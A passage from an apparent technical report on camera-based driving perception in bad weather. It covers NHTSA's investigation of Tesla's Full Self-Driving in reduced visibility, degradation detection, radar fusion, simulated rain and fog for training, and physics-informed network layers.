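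### The investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving

NHTSA's investigation of Tesla covers far fewer crashes in much more detail. Full Self-Driving (FSD) steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over. Since Tesla began dropping radar in mid-2021, the system has relied only on cameras to perceive the road ahead.

NHTSA opened the case on 17 October 2024 with a notice, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), that listed four crashes. In each, a Tesla with FSD engaged had entered an area of sun glare, fog or airborne dust. In one crash the Tesla killed a pedestrian, and another crash reportedly injured someone. NHTSA sent Tesla its first questions on 5 November in *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024).

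Tesla sent an initial response in December. In Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024), a company lawyer asked the agency to keep marked parts of the response secret permanently, arguing that competitors could use them and hostile people could smear the brand with them. These parts include Tesla's own analysis of how effective FSD is, so the public account of the case comes mostly from the agency.

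By 18 March 2026, NHTSA had counted nine crashes, one of them fatal. It closed its preliminary evaluation and opened an Engineering Analysis of about 3.2 million cars, explaining why in two notices, both titled *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). According to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*, an Engineering Analysis is the last stage before the agency closes a case or presses for a recall. NHTSA typically completes one within 18 months, which would be by September 2027.

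The dispute centres on degradation detection, a system's check on whether its sensors can still detect their surroundings well enough. Tesla introduced such a check when it dropped radar. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the check either failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras or alerted the driver only immediately before impact. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes in similar environments, and in each, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or had never detected it.

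Without the video, we can't tell whether the vehicle ahead was still visible in the images or whether dust or glare had hidden it. Thick dust can hide a lorry from anyone. If the vehicle was visible, the failure was brittleness, and the system failed at something basic, since vehicles are large and familiar.

Tesla began developing an update to its degradation detection on 28 June 2024, one day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA and seven months after the crash. By Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. It might not have prevented them, since an earlier warning helps only if it leaves the driver time to act. In March 2026, NHTSA still didn't know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it, but it expressed concern about both the original and updated versions of the detection system and said it would examine six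 more recent incidents.

In 2024, NHTSA described the alleged defect as a failure to react appropriately to reduced visibility. By March 2026, it described the defect as a failure to detect a degraded state and warn the driver. Under the later description, a driver-assistance system may lose visibility in fog, as long as it detects the loss and hands control to the driver in time.

### The questions of July 2026

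On 2 July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). It defined reduced visibility as conditions, such as airborne particles or light sources, that the vehicle cannot clear and that stop the system from properly classifying objects or the path ahead. A footnote added that wipers may clear general rain, headlights may clear darkness, and adjusting the exposure may deal with light shining into the camera.

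The footnote's definition of reduced visibility might exclude a crash on an ordinary wet night, even though AAA's tests suggest that water on the glass impairs production cars and NHTSA's own tests found that emergency braking is unreliable in low light. The definition is also partly circular, because fog counts as reduced visibility only if it stops the system from classifying things properly. That makes sense for finding defects, but no one could use the definition to calculate how often FSD fails in fog, because it leaves out the fog that FSD handles well.

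Several of NHTSA's requests would produce evidence that public research lacks. The agency asked for the greatest distance at which the system detects and classifies objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare, similar to the distance Jiang and colleagues measured on their track. It asked which conditions the system cannot recognise, how many seconds the system takes to recognise an obscured area after first seeing it, and how many more pass before the alert. It also requested any tests that Tesla ran in poor visibility before and after it dropped radar.

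NHTSA also listed 15 public statements and asked whether each implies more capability than the system has. In one, Tesla wrote that FSD could drive in whiteout conditions. In another, its chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote that FSD could operate in all conditions. He was replying to a post with a video that described FSD struggling in fog, rain and direct sunlight. A driver who believes such statements has less reason to watch the road when visibility falls.

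Tesla had until 12 August 2026 to answer NHTSA, but on 6 August the agency extended the deadline to 23 September for one request, about changes Tesla had made to reduce false detections and needless braking in poor visibility. In October, Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) still described the analysis as under way.

### Counting photons

Tesla's main technical answer to glare is a feature it calls direct photon counting. According to NHTSA, the company said on an April 2025 earnings call that the feature eliminates the degradation its cameras suffer in glare.

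Every digital camera counts photons in a loose sense, because each pixel collects electric charge in proportion to the light that reaches it. The camera then usually converts these readings into a picture with a much narrower range of brightness. Tesla's claim plausibly means that its network now works from the readings themselves. Suppose a sensor records values up to 4,095, and the conversion turns everything above 1,000 into the maximum of 255. A pedestrian at 1,300 in front of a road at 1,700 vanishes from the picture because both become 255, but a network that receives the original readings could use the difference of 400 to find the pedestrian.

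On this reading, the feature would reduce the problem of glare but not eliminate it, because glare strong enough to saturate the sensor would still hide the pedestrian. It would help even less with dust and thick fog, which remove the contrast before the light reaches the lens. NHTSA has asked which cars have the feature, how Tesla tested it, and whether it would have improved detection in each crash.

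### Nine crashes and an unknown number of miles

Nobody can calculate a failure rate from the nine crashes, because nobody has published how many miles FSD drives in glare, fog and dust. As an illustration, if the cars had driven a billion miles in total and 2% of those were in such conditions, nine crashes would be about one every 2.2 million miles. If the share were 0.1%, the rate would be 20 times as high, at about one every 110,000 miles. NHTSA has asked Tesla for its monthly mileage by driving mode and vehicle model, but not by weather. A fair judgement would also require the crash rate of human drivers in the same conditions.

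The count of nine is probably too low. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying and analysing all such crashes uniformly, which the agency believes could have led to under-reporting. Because NHTSA looked specifically for crashes in poor visibility, its file cannot be used to estimate how common glare and dust are among FSD crashes as a whole.

After a crash, it can be hard to establish even whether the driving system was on. Digital Trends reports that a Tesla drove through cones and flares on a closed Californian freeway on 13 October 2026 and seriously injured two police officers in a parked patrol car. The driver reportedly said that he had been asleep with FSD engaged. Investigators had not confirmed this or established that darkness or the flashing lights affected the cameras. NHTSA counts a crash as relevant if FSD was engaged at any point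 from 15 seconds before it began, which allows for drivers who take over at the last moment. A car at 65 mph (105 km/h) travels about 440 m in that time.

The nine crashes are better evidence of how the system fails than of how often it fails. One well-documented case would show that a car can drive into glare without a timely warning, and NHTSA has several such cases.

### How a car can check its own sight

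Bajpayee, in *DRIVE Labs*, describes an older degradation detector from the chip maker Nvidia, called ClearSightNet. It works as follows:

1. A small neural network receives the same picture as the driving software.
2. It marks regions with no usable information, such as those behind mud or snow, or those that the sun has saturated.
3. It separately marks regions that are only impaired, for example by droplets, fog or glare.
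4. It calculates the share of the picture that each kind covers.
5. The car then declines to engage, asks the driver to clean the glass, or gives less weight to what the camera reports in those regions.

The network takes about a millisecond per frame, so speed isn't an obstacle. Its two kinds of region roughly separate nuisances that destroy information from those that software could undo.

Hatfalvi (2022), in *Introspective Perception through Identifying Blur, Light Direction, and Angle-of-View*, argues that a detector should also identify what degraded the image, because the remedy depends on it. A robot can reduce motion blur by slowing down and fix underexposure by turning on a light, but if it mistakes either for poor focus, it will refocus the lens without improving the image. She tested the idea on a robot choosing which block to remove from a pile, a task very different from driving.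 For a car, the equivalent remedies might be to wash the glass, change the exposure or slow down.

A network that judges its own sight can be wrong with high confidence. Suppose that it gives each picture one score $z_c$ for "clear" and another $z_d$ for "degraded". The usual formula turns these into a probability:

$$P(\text{clear}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(z_c - z_d)}}.$$

If "clear" scores 4 points more than "degraded", the formula gives "clear" a probability of 98%. It doesn't measure whether the network was trained on similar pictures. The probabilities may be roughly right for pictures like those in the training data, but a new kind of dust cloud can get as high a "clear" score as a clear road. It therefore matters how many of Tesla's training examples contain fog, glare and dust, and NHTSA has also asked for that number.

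If pale dust completely hides a grey lorry, the image may look like an empty road under a pale sky, with no sign of the lorry for the network to detect. Earlier frames could help, since a lorry that was visible a second ago is unlikely to have vanished, but only if the system tracks the lorry over time and is designed to assume that it persists.

The degradation detector can also fail for the same reason as the driving network it checks. Suppose the driving network misses the vehicle ahead in 10% of encounters with dust, and the detector misses the dust in 10%. Both failures happen together in 1% of encounters if they are independent, but could do so in as many as 10% if the same unfamiliar dust causes both. When two networks share a camera and similar training data, their failures are unlikely to be independent.

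Even a good detector must trade missed warnings against false ones. Imagine 100,000 minutes of driving, of which 100 have badly degraded vision.

| Setting | Degraded minutes detected | Degraded minutes missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive (95% detected, 1% false alarms) | 95 | 5 | 999 |
| Strict (70% detected, 0.1% false alarms) | 70 | 30 | 100 |

On the sensitive setting, only one alarm in 11 or 12 is correct, and drivers will soon learn to ignore them. The strict setting is less annoying but misses six times as many dangerous minutes. NHTSA has asked Tesla for the actual counts and thresholds for two versions of its detector. It has also asked why Tesla changed the alert for degraded FSD from red to yellow and removed the chime in 2024. Frequent false alarms are one possible reason, but drivers are also more likely to miss a quieter alert when the warning is correct.

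A correct alert may still come too late. By the stopping formula, a car at 105 km/h on a dry road needs about 117 m to stop if the driver takes two seconds to react. If fog lets the camera detect vehicles only 60 m ahead, an alert given when a vehicle comes into view is too late for the car to stop before reaching it. The car would already have to have slowed to about 66 km/h to stop within that distance. A detector that estimates how far the camera can see would therefore be more useful than one that only reports whether vision is good or bad. A car could in principle predict glare by using the time, its position and its heading to calculate that the sun will be in the lens after the next bend, but it couldn't predict a dust cloud this way.

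### Cameras alone, or cameras with radar and lidar

Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes two arguments Musk has made for using only cameras. He said Tesla's vision became so good that radar reduced the signal-to-noise ratio. He also said that people drive with eyes and biological neural networks, so cameras and artificial neural networks should be the general solution.

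The comparison with people shows that a road is usually drivable by sight, but not that a camera sees as well as an eye in low sun, or that sight is enough in thick fog, where careful people slow down or stop. As Jalopnik argues, the comparison is also no reason to reject a sensor that can detect what people can't.

The argument about noise is better than it may look. Suppose that a camera measures the distance to a car with a typical error of 1 m, and a radar with an independent error of 3 m. Averaging the two readings gives an error of

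$$\sqrt{0.5^2 \times 1^2 + 0.5^2 \times 3^2} \approx 1.6 \text{ m},$$

which is worse than the camera alone. But averaging is a poor way to combine them. The best weights are 0.9 for the camera and 0.1 for the radar, and the error is then 0.95 m, slightly better than the camera's. With the right weights, an extra independent sensor never makes this kind of estimate worse.

If fog raises the camera's error to 20 m, the combined error is about 18 m with the clear-day weights and just under 3 m with new weights that rely almost entirely on the radar. The radar therefore helps very little on a clear day and a great deal in fog, but only if the system detects that the camera has become unreliable. The recordings by Bijelic and colleagues support this, since their network beat existing methods by adjusting the weights.

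Musk wrote in private messages to Electrek's editor that "vision with high-resolution radar would be better than pure vision", according to the site's *NHTSA targets Tesla's 'Radar Saves Us' document in FSD crash probe* (2026). But he held that no such radar existed and that ordinary radar made driving less safe. The editor, a persistent critic of Tesla, replied that high-resolution radars were already available. Electrek also reports that Tesla engineers tried to talk Musk out of removing radar because they feared crashes when rain or sun blinded the cameras.

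Electrek's headline includes the title of an internal document that Tesla gave to NHTSA in the first phase of the case. The agency considers the document relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system, and has asked for the test records behind it. The contents are not public, but Electrek guesses from the title that the document almost certainly contains an analysis in which radar detects what cameras miss.

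Critics of Tesla can overstate the benefits of other sensors. The lidar that Bijelic and colleagues tested in thick fog lost at least three-quarters of its range, yet Jalopnik claims that low visibility has little effect on radar or lidar. The claim is roughly true of radar. Extra sensors also don't prevent every collision. Cars from Waymo, a robotaxi company that uses lidar and radar as well as cameras, have injured or killed pets in several cases. Dagens PS's *Teslas robottaxi under lupp* reports that, after these cases, Musk acknowledged that small animals on dark roads are difficult for Tesla's cameras.

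A direct test would drive the same cars on the same foggy roads with the radar on and then off, and count late detections and false braking. NHTSA has requested comparisons from when Tesla dropped radar, which might come close to such a test. For now, the evidence supports adding radar for fog and dust, which radio waves pass through. The case is weaker for glare, where a better camera sensor may preserve much of the information. Published evidence doesn't establish how many of the nine crashes radar would have prevented.

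### When there is no driver to warn

A robotaxi has no driver to alert. According to Dagens PS, Tesla's Cybercab has no steering wheel or pedals, so nobody on board could take over. EVMagz reports that before Tesla launched its robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, NHTSA asked how the system would react to glare, fog, airborne dust, rain and snow.

The operator of such a service has to set limits in advance. It can cancel trips when the forecast is bad, keep cars off exposed roads, lower their speed, or have them pull over when their sensors degrade. Forecasts help with a snowstorm, which arrives over hours and covers a whole city, but they help little with low sun at the end of one street or dust behind a lorry. The car therefore still needs a reliable way to detect when its sensors are degraded. Pulling over is also hard in that state, because the car has to see well enough to find a safe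 place to stop.

Because of these limits, a safety record covers only the weather in which the cars drove. If a service pauses in fog, a low crash rate is not evidence that its cars can drive safely in fog. An operator that wants to relax the limits needs other evidence, such as results from a test track, a supervised car or a simulator.

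## Training on simulated weather, and removing weather from images

The least invasive way to use physics in perception is to build it into the training data without changing the network. A program adds rain, drops or fog to labeled clear photographs, and an ordinary network trains on the results. The same programs can produce matched pairs of wet and dry images, which can be used to train another network to clean images before they reach the detector.

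### Drawing rain onto a clear photograph

For each picture, Halder and colleagues need the distance to every pixel and a chosen rainfall rate. Their program then works as follows:

1. Reduce the contrast of distant parts of the scene, to represent the many drops too small in the picture to cover a pixel.
2. Simulate the fall of every drop at least 1 mm wide, and calculate where its streak starts and ends while the shutter is open, allowing for the speed of the car.
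3. Choose the closest match from a library of 20 streaks, each in 10 versions because falling drops wobble, and stretch it to fit.
4. Estimate the light around the drop by warping the photograph into a rough panorama, and set the streak's brightness and colour from it.
5. Blur the streak if it is out of focus, and blend it into the picture.
6. Restore the picture's original average brightness, as a camera's automatic exposure would.

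The fourth step is a guess because a photograph shows only part of the surroundings. The streaks can come out too bright or too dark when the picture contains too much or too little sky. The program also leaves out splashes and wet surfaces, because simulating them would require knowing what everything in the scene is made of.

Thirty-five people rated how realistic the rain looked. On a scale from 0 to 1, real photographs averaged 0.78, these renderings 0.57 and the best earlier method 0.41. Halder and colleagues then ran 12 networks, trained without the rendered rain, on the altered pictures. At 200 mm an hour, a rate that usually lasts only a few minutes outside the tropics, the six object detectors lost between 12 and 30% of their clear-weather scores. Networks that label every pixel lost almost 60% in strong rain, and one of them, ESPNet, lost 85%.

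Real rain hurt detectors more than these figures suggest. On nuScenes, a driving dataset with real rainy recordings, the detector Faster R-CNN scored 19.5 mAP in clear weather and 10.1 in rain, a loss of 48%. The datasets differ, so the comparison is loose, but a later test with one detector on nuScenes images also found real rain harder. Tremblay, Halder and colleagues (2020), in *Rain rendering for evaluating and improving robustness to bad weather*, found that rendered rain of 200 mm an hour cut YOLOv2's score by 41%, while real rain cut it by half. The real rain was surely much lighter. The recordings show dark skies and out-of-focus drops on the lens, but no visible falling rain. The rendered rain therefore seems to leave out much of what makes real rain difficult.

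### Retraining for real rain

Halder and colleagues continued training networks on rendered rain to make them more robust, starting at 25 mm an hour and working up to 100. Training from scratch on rain had failed. On real rainy images from nuScenes, Faster R-CNN improved from 10.1 to 11.6 mAP, closing 16% of the gap to clear weather. PSPNet, which labels pixels, improved from 18.7 to 25.6, closing 31% of its gap. The PSPNet test used only 25 hand-labelled rainy images.

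Tremblay and colleagues added a competing method, CycleGAN, which does not model optics. It is a generative adversarial network, or GAN, in which one network alters images while a second learns to distinguish the results from real ones, which trains the first to produce more realistic images. CycleGAN learned to turn clear images into rainy ones from thousands of nuScenes frames, without needing images of the same street in both kinds of weather. It makes the sky gloomy and the road shiny but does not produce convincing falling rain. A hybrid method applies the GAN first and then adds physics-based rain streaks and haze.

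In a new survey of 67 people, the GAN's pictures scored 0.68 for realism, close to the 0.77 of real photographs. The hybrid scored 0.52 and the physical rain alone 0.44. People apparently found the physical rain less realistic because it lacked wet surfaces. Few of them probably checked the geometry, since one GAN picture showed a pole's reflection in the middle of a street where there was no pole.

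The ranking changed when Tremblay and colleagues retrained networks on the pictures and tested them on real pictures. In the table, mAP is for YOLOv2, and the last column is the error of Monodepth2, a network that estimates distances.

| Preparation | mAP, clear | mAP, real rain | Distance error, real rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5 | 16.3 | 3.53 |
| Retrained on physical rain | 33.5 | 19.7 | 3.54 |
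| Retrained on GAN rain | 32.3 | 18.1 | 3.40 |
| Retrained on hybrid rain | 30.6 | 19.7 | 3.29 |
| Not retrained, rain removed from the picture first | 32.6 | 18.3 | 3.09 |

Training on the physics-based rain improved detection about twice as much as training on the GAN's rain, although people found the physics-based rain much less realistic. Evidently, the images that look most realistic to people are not always the most useful for training a detector. The result is not very reliable, however, because the 609 rainy test images come from only 15 scenes, and another table in the same paper gives lower scores (24.7 in clear weather and 11.1 in rain) for what appears to be the same unretrained detector.

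Even the best method recovered only about a fifth of what YOLOv2 had lost in real rain. On rendered rain of 200 mm an hour, retraining raised its score from 20.4 to 31.0, recovering three-quarters of the loss, even though the heaviest rain in training was 100 mm an hour. Much of what the network learned was therefore specific to the simulator's rain, and testing only on rendered images would have overstated the benefit of retraining.

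### Drops on the glass, one ray at a time

The real recordings show drops on the lens, so a simulator of those drops might be more useful than one of falling streaks. At a workshop in 2019, Hao and colleagues presented a network, trained on their ray-traced drops, that removes drops from images.

The simulation placed 50 to 70 drops on an imaginary sheet of glass 20 to 40 cm in front of the camera and used Cityscapes photographs as the background, which gave about 30,000 training pictures. It also produced an exact map of the pixels the drops cover. Such a map is hard to draw for a real photograph because a blurred drop has no sharp edge.

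The simulation still makes several simplifications. It treats every drop as a slice of a sphere, although gravity makes real drops sag and run, and it treats the whole street as a flat picture 8 to 15 m away. Its drops are also large, at 0.8 to 1.5 cm, while falling raindrops measure at most about 1 cm according to Halder and colleagues.

The removal network has three parts, which follow the blending equation for a wet lens:

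1. The first part marks the pixels that drops cover.
2. The second paints a new background, with errors inside drops counting 20 times as much as errors elsewhere. It receives a map of the picture's edges as an extra clue.
3. The program pastes the new background into the marked areas, and the third part smooths the joins.

The first part tended to miss the rims of drops, so Hao and colleagues enlarged every marked area slightly before pasting. They scored the results by peak signal-to-noise ratio, or PSNR:

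$$\mathrm{PSNR} = 20 \log_{10}\!\left(\frac{255}{e}\right),$$

where $e$ is the typical (root-mean-square) error in brightness levels. Higher is better, and halving the error adds 6 points. The full network reached 41.3 on simulated drops, an error of about 2 levels. Without the enlarged areas it scored 39.2, and the second part alone scored 37.7. The best earlier method, by Qian and colleagues, scored 37.8 after training on the same pictures. Separating the drops from the background, as the equation does, therefore seems to have helped.

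The advantage mostly disappeared on real drops. Qian and colleagues had photographed scenes through clean glass and through glass sprayed with water. Their network scored 30.8 on those pictures, and a version of the new network scored 30.2. That version had also trained on the real pairs, with only rough maps of the drops. The comparison therefore doesn't measure whether training on simulated drops prepares a network for real ones, which a car maker would want to know.

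*RainGAN* later described these synthetic drops as still far from real images, and *Adherent Raindrop Removal with Self Supervised Attention Maps* (2019) called the assumption that drops are spherical very limiting. The 2019 paper also reported that its own, more realistic drops helped a removal network generalise better than existing datasets did. This result supports simulating the optics more carefully, although a larger and more varied training set could have the same effect.

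### What a raindrop-removal contest rewards

Recent contests use real drops. *NTIRE 2026 The Second Challenge on Day and Night Raindrop Removal* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes one in which 17 teams submitted complete entries for cleaning 593 photographs. The photographs were taken by day and by night, with the camera focused either on the drops or on the scene behind them. The 14,139 training images included clean versions of the same scenes. The winning team reached a PSNR of 28.3, which corresponds to a typical error of about 10 brightness levels.

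The winners relied on having several test photographs of the same scene with the drops in different places. They took the median of the cleaned versions, which removes many of the remaining marks. The first two teams also trained their networks further on such combined pictures, and the teams in fourth and fifth place combined pictures of the same scene in other ways. A security camera could do something similar, but the method is less suited to a moving car, whose view changes in every frame.

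RetinexDualV2, which came fourth in the contest with a PSNR of 27.2, gives its network explicit physical information. It estimates how strongly drops affect each pixel and splits the picture into the reflectance of surfaces and the light falling on them. The winning network had no such structure, but it was over three times as large, so comparing the two results doesn't isolate the effect of the physics.

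The scoring covered only image quality, and a restored image can score well even when it leaves out something critical. Suppose a network restores a street scene perfectly except that it replaces a pedestrian with road. If the pedestrian fills 0.1% of the frame and each of those pixels is off by 100 levels, the root-mean-square error over the whole frame is $100\sqrt{0.001}$, or 3.2 levels. The PSNR is then 38.1 dB, almost 10 dB above the winner's average.

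Some methods for removing raindrops could paint over a pedestrian because they treat a drop as a hole to fill. *Unsupervised Raindrop Removal from a Single Image using Conditional Diffusion Models* (2025) fills the hole with a diffusion model, an image generator that turns random noise into a picture step by step. If the core of the drop hides a child, such a model can replace it with plausible pavement. The original image would still contain a smear that a degradation detector could flag.

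### Does cleaning a picture help the detector?

In the last row of the rain table, removing rain from the images before detection raised YOLOv2 from 16.3 to 18.3 mAP in real rain, a smaller gain than from retraining on physical rain. For estimating distances, removing rain worked better than any other method. But it also reduced the error in clear weather from 2.96 to 2.25, a larger improvement than in rain, so removing rain can't be the whole explanation. The rain-removal network was trained on hybrid rain, so this approach depended on the simulator, as retraining did.

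More recent results in fog are less favourable to cleaning. In *FR-DETR*, Nguyen and Le (2026) used the fog equation to add fog to Pascal VOC, an older collection of labelled photographs, and also tested on RTTS, a set of real foggy pictures. The first row of the table below shows the detector RT-DETR without cleaning and apparently without fog in its training. The next five rows add a ready-made cleaning network in front of it.

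| Method | Average precision, simulated fog | Average precision, real fog | Frames per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preparation | 73.2 | 41.6 | 54 |
| Cleaned by ConvIR | 75.0 | 41.7 | 17 |
| Cleaned by PHATNet | 73.2 | 38.4 | 25 |
| Cleaned by Histoformer | 75.2 | 41.6 | 1.5 |
| Cleaned by DCPT | 76.6 | 39.7 | 12 |
| Cleaned by MoceIR | 75.8 | 39.1 | 2 |
| Trained on foggy pictures | 76.1 | 41.7 | 54 |
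| Cleaner and detector trained together (CPA) | 77.2 | 42.0 | 13 |
| FR-DETR | 77.9 | 43.5 | 32 |

Four of the five cleaning networks helped the detector in simulated fog, but none helped usefully in real fog, and three made it worse there. DCPT, the best on simulated fog, lowered the detector's score by nearly 2 points on real fog. This fits the optics, since cleaning can help only by making an image more like those the detector was trained on. A cleaning network applied to a kind of fog absent from its own training may instead leave marks that were also absent from the detector's training images. All five networks also slowed the detector severely.

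Training on simulated fog did little better, adding 2.9 points in simulated fog and 0.1 in real fog. This is a poor result for using physics to create training data, because the fog equation is sound. The problem may be the distances it uses, since Pascal VOC photographs don't include them and a program has to estimate or invent them.

FR-DETR gained the most in real fog through a change to the network. It keeps RT-DETR's basic design and adds two modules, neither of which contains an equation for fog. Both work on the network's internal features rather than the image. The first splits these features into coarse and fine detail, adjusting the boundary between them for each image. It uses the fine detail to find outlines and the coarse detail to identify objects. The second takes the detector's first rough guesses and strengthens the features around them before the next stage refines the boxes.

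The new design added 1.7 points in real fog over the same detector with the same foggy training, which had itself added only 0.1. On a harder collection of intense fog, rain and snow, average precision was 3.8 without preparation, at most 4.5 with cleaning, 8.2 with training on bad-weather pictures from the same collection, and 10.8 for FR-DETR. Training on bad weather evidently works well when the test weather resembles it, though even the highest of these scores is very low.

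### Learning the weather instead of calculating it

Snow is harder to calculate than fog, because it covers surfaces and changes their shape as well as filling the air. *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning* (2020) therefore proposes learning a model of the weather from pictures and then training against the worst weather it can produce. Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, later included the method in his doctoral thesis. Its objective is

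$$\min_w \; \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\delta} \; \ell\big(G(x, \delta),\, y;\, w\big)\right].$$

Here $x$ is a photograph, $y$ its label, $w$ the network's weights and $\ell$ the loss. $G$ is the weather model, which turns a sunny picture into a snowy one, and $\delta$ is a short list of numbers (eight in most of the experiments) that control how heavy the snow is. The inner part of the formula finds the settings that give the highest loss, and the outer part adjusts the weights to reduce that loss.

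For some changes, such as rotation, $G$ is a known formula. For snow, a network called MUNIT learns $G$ from sunny and snowy pictures of different scenes by separating the content of each picture from the conditions at the time. Training then searches for snow settings in one of three ways. The simplest picks them at random. The second tries several random settings and keeps those with the highest loss, so if three attempts give losses of 0.2, 1.5 and 0.4, training uses the settings that gave 1.5. The third follows the slope of the loss towards harder settings.

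This approach concentrates on the worst cases, as Yuille and Liu wanted. An engineer could just as easily use a physical rain simulator as $G$. The main weakness is that the training depends entirely on $G$. If some setting can hide a stop sign completely, the search will favour it, and the network will be penalised for not recognising a sign that is no longer visible. If $G$ has not learned how snow sticks to a lens, the network gets no practice with that.

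Tremblay and colleagues' GAN tended to blur the whole picture, because its rainy training pictures contained blurred drops on the lens and it couldn't separate them from the scene. They add that such GANs work poorly on pictures from other datasets, whereas the physical program can add rain to any photograph if the camera and the distances in the scene are known. CycleGAN also processes each frame separately, so its weather can flicker in a video. Image and video generators have improved a lot since then, and newer ones may well avoid the blur and the flicker. But people's ratings of their videos wouldn't show whether they help detectors, because in 2020 the pictures people preferred were less useful for detection.

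Physical simulation can also get severity wrong. In *Fractured Glass, Failing Cameras*, Prabhakar, Girnar and Kusari (2026) simulated how stress spreads through glass and drew the resulting cracks over driving pictures. On BDD100K, one detector's average precision for pedestrians fell from 66 to 26 with simulated cracks, but only to 54 with photographs of real cracks laid over the same pictures. The real cracks came from a stock-photo site, so they may not be typical of windscreens either.

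### Physical accuracy or any added variety?

The retrained detectors improved in real rain, even though they were trained on simulated falling streaks and rain haze, while the real test pictures show drops on the lens and no visible streaks. The accuracy of the simulated streaks, which included 10 kinds of wobble, can therefore hardly explain the gain. More probably, the network learned to cope with lower contrast and with small obstructions of any kind, and much cruder alterations might have had the same effect. This matters in practice because the program took about two minutes per picture on one processor core to simulate rain at 100 mm an hour.

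Some of the 3.4-point gain in rain may come from the extra training rather than from the rain in the pictures. YOLOv2 had already been trained on clear nuScenes pictures, and the retraining added 1,000 more nuScenes pictures with labels. Its score in clear weather also rose by a point after training on physical rain. Tremblay and colleagues don't report a detector retrained on the same 1,000 pictures without rain, which would show how much of the gain came from the extra training.

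They also came close to directly comparing crude and realistic rain. Their survey included three cruder renderings from other researchers, which people rated between 0.08 and 0.30 for realism, but they didn't train a detector on any of them. The GAN comparison can't replace that test, because the GAN adds wetness and gloom instead of streaks and haze, and it also blurs the picture.

Generic augmentation is the best available baseline for how much easily produced variety in training images helps. When Zhao and colleagues blended training photographs with unrelated patterns, their detector recovered about half of the performance it had lost in bad weather, compared with about a fifth for physics-based simulated rain on nuScenes. An improvement after training on simulated rain is therefore not enough to show that the simulated optics caused it. The comparison doesn't show that generic patterns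 are better, because the detectors, images and weather all differ.

On this evidence, added variety probably accounts for most of the gain in detection so far. The case for physical accuracy is stronger in testing, where an engineer can raise the rainfall from 5 to 200 mm an hour over the same street and see where a detector begins to fail. Neither CycleGAN nor a collection of real recordings allows this. Physical accuracy may also matter more for adherent droplets, which refract the scene in ways that random blobs don't imitate. An experiment could test this by training three copies of one detector on equal numbers of pictures, one copy on clear pictures, one on pictures with random blobs and one on pictures with ray-traced drops, and then driving with all three behind the same wet windscreen.

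## Models that contain the physics of image formation

Simulated rain changes the training pictures but not the network's design. Other researchers build physical knowledge into the network or the loss, so the network doesn't have to learn from examples that, say, halving the light halves every pixel value.

Kadambi and colleagues sort these methods by where they add the physics. According to UCLA Samueli, it can go into the dataset, for example as tags that record how fast an object can move or how much it weighs. It can go into the architecture, as a filter that encodes physical properties of what the camera picks up. Or it can go into the loss, where physical knowledge guides what the network learns from the data. For example, if a network splits a photograph into a map of albedo and a map of light, the loss could penalize any difference between the photograph and the product of the two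 maps.

### Two ways to combine an equation with a network

In residual physics, an equation gives a first estimate and the network learns to correct it. In the earlier fog example, the equation put a nearly black car 46 m away. If a laser measures 50 m, the network learns to output +4 m instead of 50 m. It has to learn only the effects the equation omits, such as patchy fog, which may take fewer examples than learning the whole relationship between fog and distance.

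*Physics vs. Learned Priors* (2022), a paper on designing cameras and software together, uses the name differently, for methods that train a network on targets computed by a physical model. Its example is a CT scanner, which reconstructs a slice of the body from X-rays taken at many angles. A standard formula, filtered back projection, does this well given enough angles. A network can learn to produce the same slice from fewer angles, with the formula's result as its target. The network then also learns any errors in the formula, whereas a network that learns corrections from real measurements can remove them.

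In physical fusion, the equation's result becomes an extra input. A detector might receive each foggy photograph together with a distance map calculated from the fog equation, and training would determine how much the map affects the detections. Training can reduce the map's influence to nothing, but it will do so only if the map is unreliable in the training pictures. If those pictures all show uniform fog in daylight, the network will come to depend on the map and may then fail at night, when headlights make the calculated distances wrong.

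### Ratios that cancel the light

A network's first layer could replace brightness with a quantity that depends less on the light. Lambert's law applies to red, green and blue separately. If white light falls on a matt surface, each colour's pixel value is its albedo times the same factor $s$, which combines the strength of the light with the cosine of its angle. The red share of the total is therefore

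$$r = \frac{R}{R+G+B} = \frac{\rho_R\, s}{(\rho_R + \rho_G + \rho_B)\, s} = \frac{\rho_R}{\rho_R + \rho_G + \rho_B}.$$

Since $s$ cancels, $r$ depends only on the paint. The red surface from the robot experiments, with pixel values of (180, 40, 30), has an $r$ of 0.72, which stays the same when the light halves. On the pitched roof, both slopes have the same $r$ as long as some light reaches them, so the ridge no longer produces an edge that flips between morning and evening.

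But the ratio also removes information that a driver needs. White paint and grey asphalt both have an $r$ of one third, so the lane markings vanish. The ratio is also unreliable in the dark. At a twentieth of the light, the red surface's pixel values should be about (9, 2, 1.5), but sensor noise could make them (7, 4, 3) in one frame and (11, 1, 1) in the next, and $r$ would jump from 0.50 to 0.85. Glare adds to the pixel values instead of multiplying them, so it doesn't cancel. In the earlier example, it lowers $r$ from 0.72 to 0.58.

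Dividing one pixel by its neighbour in the same colour channel instead cancels the strength and colour of the light, if both pixels receive the same light, and leaves the ratio of the two albedos. A lane marking with a pixel value of 200 beside asphalt with a value of 80 gives a ratio of 2.5 at noon, and the ratio is still 2.5 at dusk, when both values are lower. But the two slopes of the roof receive different light, so the ridge between them reappears in the ratio.

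### A first layer for day and night

Lengyel, Garg and colleagues (2021), in *Zero-Shot Day-Night Domain Adaptation with a Physics Prior*, tested several such formulas as the first layer of a neural network, which they call CIConv, for colour-invariant convolution. The most successful version, W, works like this:

1. Mix the red, green and blue values into an overall brightness $E$ and two measures of colour. One is roughly red minus blue, and the other is roughly red and blue minus green.
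2. Blur each of the three slightly, and measure how fast it changes across and up the picture.
3. Divide each of these six rates of change by $E$.
4. Square the results, add them up and take the logarithm.
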